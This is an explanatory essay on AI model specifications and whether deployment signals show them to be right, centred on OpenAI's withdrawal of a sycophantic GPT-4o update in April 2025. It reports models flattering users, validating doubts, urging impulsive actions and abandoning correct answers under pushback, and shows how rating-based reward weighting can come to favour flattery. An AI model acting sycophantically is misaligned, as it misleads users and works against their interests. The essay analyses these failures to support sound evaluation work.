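# Deployment Outcomes as Evidence About AI Model Specifications

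## What is a model specification, and what would count as evidence that it is right?

A model specification, or spec, is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. It covers choices that the model's general ability doesn't settle, such as whether to help with a business plan for a tobacco company, how to answer a user who insists that the Earth is flat, and how frankly to criticise a poem. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and had revised it twice by the end of April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. OpenAI has revised it further since then, including in August 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new document of this kind, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026.

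Once people use a model, its maker also collects ratings, complaints, reports of harm and usage figures. Whether these can show that the model's specification is right or wrong depends on what a specification is and which of its possible faults one is looking for.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. It also includes separate commentary for human readers and short sample replies labelled as compliant or as violations. Each instruction has a level of authority. No message can override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions on serious harm. OpenAI, outside software developers and users can change the rules at lower levels. Context alone can override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

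Anthropic's document has fewer rules and more explanation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith favour cultivating good judgement over strict procedures, apart from a short list of hard constraints such as a ban on serious help with a biological weapons attack. They concede that judgement adapts to new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". This makes it harder to learn from deployment, because an observer can usually tell whether a model broke a rule but will find it much harder to establish whether it judged wisely.

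### One rule, from text to reply

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. OpenAI's rule against it has user-level authority, so a user can switch it off, but only by explicit request. On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not vary with how the user phrases the question, and the assistant should not change its position merely to agree. On matters of taste, it should give constructive criticism and not act as "a sponge that doles out praise". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, written before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were released, presents this wording as a response to criticism that the models were too agreeable, so public reaction to earlier models had already shaped the text.

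A sentence in a document changes a model only if someone trains the model on it. Developers commonly do this by giving the model example conversations to imitate and by scoring its own attempts. The score is a reward signal, which makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Anthropic uses its constitution for both purposes, to produce synthetic data (training examples written by a model) and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a Bloomberg report. OpenAI also trains its models towards its Model Spec but leaves the training recipe out of the document, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as "an interface, not an implementation". To apply the sycophancy rule through ranking, a developer might have a model draft two critiques of the same weak poem and a human or automated judge pick the more candid one,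 then train the model towards replies of that sort.

The intended result can be undramatic. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem does not follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. In the compliant reply, the assistant praises the poem's specificity, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllable pattern as something to try. In the violating reply, the assistant is also friendly but only praises the poem's specificity, and OpenAI faults it for not mentioning the syllable pattern. A user who was hoping for encouragement might well prefer the violating reply.

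A model's replies can depart from its specification. *SpecEval* cites the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively sycophantic, contrary to a rule its developer had already published.

### Conformance and correctness

Any reply like the one to the haiku raises separate questions of conformance and correctness. Conformance is how far a model does what its specification prescribes. Correctness is whether a model ought to behave as prescribed, by a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because there are several candidates (the user's satisfaction that evening, the user's welfare a year later, the law, the interests of people outside the conversation), and a rule can do well by one and badly by another.

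Another of OpenAI's examples shows that the two questions need different evidence. A user confesses to having cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI classes the answer that she surely will, given real remorse, as a violation, because the assistant cannot know this and is lying to reduce the user's anxiety. Reading the reply is enough to check conformance, but checking correctness would require information that replies don't contain, namely how people fare after hearing the honest answer compared with the comforting one. Somebody would first have to decide what faring well means.

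Developers have become fairly good at measuring how well a model conforms to its specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI selected 225 important clauses from its Model Spec and, with help from models, wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what compliance would mean in that case. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the note, and scores the tested model's reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

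Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their training, and the model that did the grading also received the highest score. Even a flawless version of this test would not show whether the Model Spec is right, because every part of the test is based on the Spec: the clauses, the compliance notes, the human labels that researchers used to check those notes, and the grader's instructions. If OpenAI replaced the rule against flattery with a rule requiring it and rewrote the test material to match, a model that flattered everyone would pass.

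*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, October 2026) reports real defects of this kind. The researchers built a voice agent for debt collection in Thailand, where the law forbids a collector to reveal a debt to anyone but the debtor. They wrote each creditor's procedure as a single machine-readable specification and derived from it the agent's instructions, tool limits, training examples and tests. Training on 2,506 generated conversations raised the agent's score from 15 to 40 of 43 test scenarios. The researchers then audited the specifications and the derived material, and found 11 defects.

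The derived tests had exposed eight of the 11 faults. One was serious because, in about 1% of the generated conversations, a repair step disclosed the balance to an unverified caller, which Thai law prohibits. The tests missed the other three faults. Three procedures logged a call as a success when the customer was silent, and three procedures used data fields as scratch space. In 441 of 970 recorded calls, internal text from the conversation generator had ended up in a field meant for customers. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues explain that the specification, the training examples and the tests all shared these faults, so the agent's behaviour looked compliant.

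So tests derived from a specification can catch some of its defects and miss others. They seem best at catching contradictions within the specification. In one deployment, the procedure declared no tool for recording a call's result, but the test required one. A mistake carried consistently through the specification and its tests produces no contradiction to detect.

The debt-collection study differs from OpenAI's work in ways that affect how far its findings apply to a document like the Model Spec. Its specifications are structured data, its callers were simulated, and software derived nearly all the test criteria. OpenAI's researchers reviewed every prompt and compliance note by hand, so they had some chance of noticing a foolish rule, although their job was to check the notes against the rule. OpenAI's position is harder in another respect, because no statute settles questions such as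 how candid an assistant should be about a haiku. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues could check their specification against a statute, and even so they caution that the specification encodes only one creditor's reading of the law.

### The signals that arrive after release

If a specification's text can't show that the specification is right, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is what happens after the model is released. An outcome signal is anything observed after release that people interpret as a sign of success or failure, and four kinds recur.

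| Signal | What it records | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A verdict on a reply, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers | Users who take the trouble to respond |
| Complaints | An account of something that went wrong or gave offence | Users, and also journalists, researchers and relatives |
| Incidents | A particular event in which a model caused harm, contributed to it or broke a safety rule | Monitoring software, company staff, outside investigators, those harmed |
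| Engagement | How much and how often people use the product, for example the share who return each day | Every user, through the company's logs |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several decisions that rested on such signals. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In January 2026 it shortened the default time its GPT-5.2 model spends thinking, after observing that users preferred faster responses. That March it adjusted the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, noting that tone problems do not always show up in benchmarks. In each case OpenAI changed the model or its settings, and the notes list no accompanying change to the Model Spec. A signal can therefore be strong enough to make a company withdraw a release and still provide little evidence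 about whether the specification is right.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, a company may count approving ratings because it cannot directly observe whether its answers helped people. Once someone optimises a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the quantity it stands for, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the results most likely comes from the versions and not from the kind of people using them. But the versions may differ in many ways at once, which can lead to confounding, where the effects of several changes are mixed and can't be separated. On 28 May 2026, for instance, OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant and, in the same update, removed canvas, a feature for writing and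 coding. If complaints had risen in June, OpenAI could not have determined from the count alone whether people disliked the new style or missed the old feature.

A lagging indicator changes only after the thing it measures has happened. The content flags of June 2025 are an example, since the monitoring tools could flag only requests the model had already received or outputs it had already produced. When a result is years away, researchers sometimes use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict the later result.

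### How OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own documents

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that most changes to its Model Spec are driven by public issues and feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, changes in its behaviour and safety policies, and new capabilities and products. According to the release notes, for example, the September 2025 revision added principles for agents that act on a user's behalf and incorporated suggestions from a public consultation, while the August 2026 revision dropped guidance that only older models had needed. Evidence from deployment can influence the spec, mainly through public feedback, and OpenAI writes of learning from real-world use. However, it does not say what pattern of ratings or complaints would lead it to conclude that a rule was wrong.

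OpenAI also named three criteria of success for the document:

- Legibility: people inside and outside the company can form accurate expectations of how models will behave, and can point to the text when a model surprises them.
- Actionability: staff can use the document to design evaluations, diagnose incidents and make consistent product decisions.
- Revisability: the document can change as OpenAI learns, without becoming an unstable moving target.

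These three criteria are reasonable for a public rulebook, but none of them measures effects on users. A specification that plainly told the model to praise every poem could meet all three. Legibility comes closest to such a measure, because a survey could test what people expect of a model, but a person can predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be worse off for using it.

OpenAI does hint at a standard of correctness elsewhere in the same account, where it points to a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If some of the time people spend with ChatGPT does not benefit them, heavy use alone cannot show that the Model Spec is right. OpenAI would still need a way to distinguish beneficial from non-beneficial time, and the three criteria do not provide one.

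Anthropic's published commitments are also more about whether Claude conforms to its constitution than about whether the constitution is correct. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith promise to be open about such departures, for example in system cards, the reports that Anthropic issues about its models. They also expect that parts of their current thinking will later look misguided, perhaps deeply wrong, and they intend to revise the text as their understanding improves. In that passage, they do not name a measurement that Anthropic could use to identify those parts.

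## What happened when OpenAI withdrew a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw the update because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI published a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal, and gave details of the training and testing on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The three accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clear a warning OpenAI had before the launch.

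### The version called HH

Engineers prepared many candidate versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers wanted a model that was better at science and coding and had more of vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

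Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that the decision to track usage in early 2023 was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, his team treated the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as a main measure of progress.

The A/B test was one of several checks OpenAI ran before a launch. Offline evaluations scored a model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced model designers also did "vibe checks", in which they talked to the model and judged whether it seemed helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance,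 but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The warning came during the vibe check from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's chat software, to discuss the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because HH's sycophancy broke a published rule, whereas a manager could dismiss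 an unfamiliar tone as a matter of taste.

OpenAI launched HH despite bad impressions from the vibe checks, because of positive signals from users who had tried it. It later called this "the wrong call", and the software developer Simon Willison agrees. In his commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which shares its title with OpenAI's post, he considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

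OpenAI had relied on user preference before. In August 2024 it released a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, and admitted in the release notes that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. Users can prefer a new version in tests without anyone knowing which of its qualities they liked.

### From the release to the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its 25 April release note, OpenAI mentioned changes to how the model saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

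Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed opening a soggy cereal cafe, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, particularly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for OpenAI.

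Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly because it required no retraining, but it left the underlying model unchanged. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI recorded the reversal in its release notes on 29 April.

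### How user ratings changed the training

OpenAI makes an update like this one by first training the model on example responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's own responses and trains the model on the results. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. When these signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

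For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how an added signal can have this effect while the primary signal stays exactly the same. Suppose that training combines two scores in a weighted average:

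R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

Here P is a response's score on the primary signal, T is its score on a signal based on user ratings, and w is the weight given to T. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, so the figures below are invented. They compare two replies to a user who submitted a weak poem.

| Reply | P | T | R when w = 0 | R when w = 0.2 | R when w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
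| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

In this example, training favours candid criticism when ratings have a weight of 0 or 0.2, and flattery when the weight exceeds about 0.29. Above that point, the primary signal still ranks the candid reply higher, but the ratings outweigh it.

Ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately before combining them. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

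Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, in which teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Training several versions of the model, each without one of the changes, and measuring the sycophancy of each could help separate the causes. OpenAI reported no such comparison. User ratings are the best-supported explanation, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy they caused.

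It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first notice, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec, but on 2 May it described the ratings as an additional reward signal that the update had introduced. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before April. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced a model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

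### Did the episode show that the rule was wrong?

The Model Spec in force at the launch, published on 11 April, already prohibited HH's flattery. It told the assistant to help users and not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time". One of its examples of a violation is answering "I like whichever president you like!" when asked which president the assistant prefers. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target, not a claim that the company's models already behave perfectly. HH failed to meet that target, and such a failure gives little reason to think that the target itself is wrong.

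The training rewarded flattery too much, OpenAI did not test for it, and the people who approved the launch gave the A/B results more weight than their own experts' doubts. OpenAI could have corrected all of these faults without changing the Model Spec.

OpenAI had just tightened its rule on white lies, which is related to its rule against sycophancy. The 12 February 2025 version of its Model Spec allowed white lies that were necessary for being a good conversational partner, within limits. The April version prohibited even the white lies people tell to make each other feel better. Two weeks later, OpenAI released HH, a model that was more flattering than the one it replaced. HH's training may well have begun before the April text was final, but the rule against sycophancy was the same in both versions.

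OpenAI kept that rule after the withdrawal. In the version of 27 October 2025, the rule had the same wording, examples and user-level authority as in April. Among other changes to the document, OpenAI had by then added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which prohibits any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. In one example, a user mentions feeling a little lonely, and the assistant violates this section by replying that it wishes it could hold them and that they are very special to it.

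The October revision also extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. According to the release notes, the model should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

These additions address problems similar to those OpenAI had seen in HH, such as emotional over-reliance. But the April withdrawal is at best weak evidence that the April 2025 Model Spec had gaps outside its rule on sycophancy, which was sound. OpenAI does not attribute the additions to the HH episode, and by October it had also received many other reports of distressed users and faced lawsuits.

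The A/B test would have been a poor guide to whether the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy was correct. HH broke the rule and users preferred it, so if OpenAI had judged the rule by user preference, it might have concluded that the rule should be dropped. Public complaints a few days later would have pointed to the opposite conclusion. Neither conclusion would have been well supported, because HH differed from the other versions in several ways. Users may have preferred it for its problem-solving or memory rather than its flattery.

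### Signals that disagreed

The evidence available to OpenAI pointed in different directions, depending on who was judging the model and when.

| Evidence | Who or what produced it | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts, before the launch | Launching HH |
| A/B test | A small number of users, before the launch | Launching HH |
| Vibe checks | Model Behavior and other expert testers | Caution |
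| Complaints | Vocal users, from 25 April | Withdrawing HH |

Test users liked the model, but other users attacked it within hours. OpenAI attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that is pleasant once can become tiresome or suspicious by the tenth conversation. Publicity may also have contributed, because people who compare their conversations online soon notice that the model flatters everyone.

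The users in the A/B test may also have differed from those who complained. The test produced averages across a small sample, and an average can hide a minority who strongly dislike a model. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The outcry shows that the A/B results missed something important, but OpenAI has not published the share of users who objected, so it does not show that most people disliked HH.

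OpenAI restored the version it had released in late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI's release note of 27 March had described the improved GPT-4o as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI did not restore a version older than GG because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

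GG had been in use for about four weeks before HH replaced it, and it had not provoked a protest large enough for OpenAI to withdraw it. After the rollback, GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. The protest had led OpenAI to remove the more extreme version, but GG also broke the company's rule. Users may react more strongly to a sudden change than to a fault they are used to. If so, the absence of protest is poor evidence that a model follows its specification.

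Some of the earliest signs of trouble would have looked like success if counted as customer feedback. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI made several commitments about future updates:

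- It would treat problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of proxy measurements or expert impressions if necessary, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
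- In some cases it would run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before the launch.
- It would build better evaluations of how well models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the earlier notice, OpenAI had also said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and offer a choice of default personalities. It also planned to explore ways to gather broader, democratic feedback on how ChatGPT should behave.

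Nearly all of these promises concern how OpenAI trains, tests and releases models, which fits the diagnosis of a conformance failure. Some of the results are public. By late 2025 users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", and in March 2026 Guo and Wolfe published OpenAI's suite of tests for adherence to the Model Spec.

The promise to block launches is harder to check from outside, because a company rarely announces the models it decides not to release. Keeping it can require judgement about conflicting test results, as in a later case involving self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's everyday models, reports that in long simulated conversations, 90.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant decline. Experiments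 with real users, however, showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would continue monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

As with the launch of HH, OpenAI went ahead when results from real users were more favourable than another kind of evidence. But this time OpenAI had tested for the specific problem and published the unfavourable result. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their failure rates do not represent ordinary use. The decision may have been reasonable, but in its May 2025 commitments OpenAI did not specify how bad an offline result must be to stop a launch.

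### How sycophantic is ChatGPT in late 2026?

ChatGPT seems to have become considerably less sycophantic when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, though some users found the new model cold. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy prevalence score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its thinking model (lower is better). OpenAI has since retired all three models from ChatGPT.

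The system cards for newer models contain evidence on related behaviour. OpenAI's August 2026 card covers mental health, hallucinations and several other subjects but has no section on sycophancy. It does report how well models avoid encouraging emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI did not find statistically significant. This is an imperfect substitute for a measure of sycophancy, because a model can discourage emotional reliance and still praise poor work.

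OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned, citing tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. Those qualities matter for a model that acts on a user's behalf, but they have little to do with flattery. Sycophancy is not among the seven safety findings OpenAI lists at the start of the card.

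TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, from September 2026 ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise), reports that people find recent versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but that Reddit users disagree about whether the problem has gone. The article raises the possibility that sycophancy has only become harder to spot. ChatGPT could seem less flattering because it gives fewer compliments, yet a model that never praises users may still abandon a correct answer when they object.

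Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University found that repeated pushback could get a chatbot to endorse an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). The models typically rejected the falsehood at first but endorsed it after a few turns, so a single-question test would miss the problem. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes to address sycophancy since the study.

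Research on language models in general gives less reason for optimism. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), by the Russian journalist Губайловский (Gubailovsky), describes a Stanford University study of how known weaknesses change over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. The finding covers language models as a group, so ChatGPT may still have improved since GPT-4o.

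## When a deployed model does harm, is the specification at fault?

HH's flattery was easy to classify because OpenAI had already published a rule against it. Harm that appears after a release is usually harder to trace, because several steps separate a specification from what happens to a user, and a fault at any step can produce the same complaint.

### From the text to the outcome

A developer uses the specification to guide training, which shapes how the model behaves. The developer then builds the model into a product with added features, such as memory and a system prompt. A particular mix of people uses the product, and that mix changes over time. What happens to each user also depends on circumstances outside the developer's control.

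Suppose a woman complains that a chatbot praised her brother's plan for a restaurant and that he then lost his savings. Any of the following faults could explain her complaint.

| Link in the chain | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | The rule on feedback called for encouragement and did not require the model to mention serious risks |
| Training | The rule required candour, but the reward signals favoured praise |
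| Model behaviour | The model was candid in short conversations like those used in training, but not in one that lasted three weeks |
| Product features | Memory supplied the brother's earlier hopes for the restaurant, and the model's replies echoed them |
| Mix of users | The model behaved as it had for a year, but more people had begun to risk their savings on its advice |
| Outcome | The plan deserved the praise, and the restaurant closed because the landlord doubled the rent |

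Only the fault in the first row is clearly a reason to rewrite the rule. The change in the mix of users is a borderline case, because a rule that worked for people with harmless hobbies may be wrong for people making large financial decisions. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2025, when it realised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Real incidents often involve more than one link. HH's flattery probably came from its training, and memory may have made it worse. OpenAI first reduced it by editing the system prompt, even though the prompt had not caused it, so a fix that works does not show where the fault was.

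In other cases the product is the most likely cause. Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay from the research organisation GovAI, that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. People who saw only the comments could not tell whether they came from the prompt, the training or a deliberate policy.

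OpenAI says that its Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. The boundary is not perfectly clean, because OpenAI also promises in the Model Spec never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in ChatGPT. But if memory makes a harmless tendency harmful, every rule in the Model Spec could still be right about the behaviour it covers.

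### Why OpenAI's models depart from the Model Spec

OpenAI gives four reasons why its released models do not fully reflect the document:

- Training may lag behind the text. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, so a new rule may describe something that no released model has learned.
- Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, as it did with HH. OpenAI says it treats such cases as serious bugs.
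- Training cannot cover every situation. Some contexts are so rare that they appear only when very large numbers of people use a model.
- A model can generalise in ways its developer did not intend. It may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A model might learn, for instance, to correct false claims only when the user sounds unsure, and then agree with a user who sounds confident.

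All four reasons concern the step from the text to the model's behaviour, and none implies that a rule is wrong. The first also affects how to interpret a complaint's date. If OpenAI revises a rule in March and users complain in April, they may be describing a model trained under the old rule.

When a model's behavior doesn't match its specification, OpenAI says it may change either one. This is sensible, since a mismatch sometimes shows that the rule was poor. But if the two later match, the cause could be a better model or a more lenient specification, and outsiders would have to compare versions of the specification to find out which. Chan warns that developers could respond to public criticism by changing only their specifications and not their models.

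### How much should a spike in complaints change one's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can be used to estimate how likely it is that the specification is at fault. One lists the possible explanations for the harm, multiplies the prior probability of each by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

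The numbers here are invented for illustration. Before any complaints arrive, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is following a flawed rule, a 30% chance that the rule is sound but the model isn't following it, and a 60% chance that neither is the case. A flawed rule and a disobeyed rule would each produce a spike in complaints with probability 0.5. If neither problem exists, a spike could still come from a product feature, a new group of users or a critical news story, with probability 0.05. After a spike, the probability of a flawed rule is:

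(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.23 ≈ 0.22

The developer should now be much more confident that something is wrong, because the probability of "neither" has fallen from 60% to 13%. But the odds of a flawed rule against a disobeyed one are still 1 to 3, because the spike was equally likely under both explanations. More evidence of the same kind would not change these odds. A second, independent spike would raise the probability of a flawed rule to about 25%, and further spikes could not raise it above that.

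To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. A conformance check is the obvious candidate. Suppose it reports a violation with probability 0.9 if the model disobeyed a sound rule, and 0.1 under each of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Before the spike | After the spike | If the check then finds a violation | If the check then finds compliance |
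|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed rule | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Sound rule, not followed | 30% | 65% | 94% | 17% |
| Neither | 60% | 13% | 2% | 31% |

(One column adds up to 99% because of rounding.) Finding that the model violated the rule makes it very unlikely that the rule caused the complaints. Finding that the model complied makes the rule the most likely cause, but only at about even odds, and there is still a 31% chance that the cause is in the product, the users or the publicity. The developer would have to investigate those before rewriting anything.

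The example simplifies in two important ways. It assumes that either the rule was flawed or the model disobeyed it, though both can be true at once. It also counts complaints without considering their content. If complainants quote replies that the rule plainly prescribes, their complaints are some evidence that the model followed the rule, and the 1 to 3 odds would change.

The result also depends heavily on the quality of the check. Suppose the check reports a violation 70% of the time when the model is disobeying a sound rule, and 30% of the time otherwise. If it found no violation, the probability of a flawed rule would rise only to about 35%, and disobedience would still be the most likely explanation, at about 45%.

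### How good are the conformance checks?

*SpecEval*, a 2025 audit by researchers at Stanford University and Virginia Tech, tested whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own specification when another copy of the developer's model is the judge, a standard the researchers deliberately set low. They divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, an earlier Anthropic constitution into 49, and the rules for Sparrow, an older Google DeepMind chatbot, into 23. GPT-4.1 generated test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Anthropic's models scored 0.816 on average, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64, where 1 would mean that the judge found every reply compliant.

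These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that would draw out a range of good and bad replies. Google's score is particularly hard to interpret because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. If the company has dropped those rules, a model that breaks them is hardly at fault.

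A low score can also point to a badly written rule. OpenAI's document at the time required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic safety advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR therefore failed the test. The researchers blamed the wording of the rule, since performing CPR would prevent the harm. This is consistent with the Bayesian example, which concerns the cause of a spike in complaints. A rule that models ignore may still be bad, even though following it is unlikely to have caused harm.

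OpenAI's Model Spec Evals cover more of the current document, but Guo and Wolfe say the prompts are simple, everyday text requests with no attempt to trick the model, and that OpenAI checks behaviour involving images and autonomous agents separately. They call the result a "low-resolution view" of how well models follow the Model Spec. A good score would therefore be weak evidence about a complaint that arose from weeks of intense conversation.

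In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, and tested models on about 400 of them. Each obligation had four prompts, ranging from a direct request to one that pressured the model to violate it. Under pressure, GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed.

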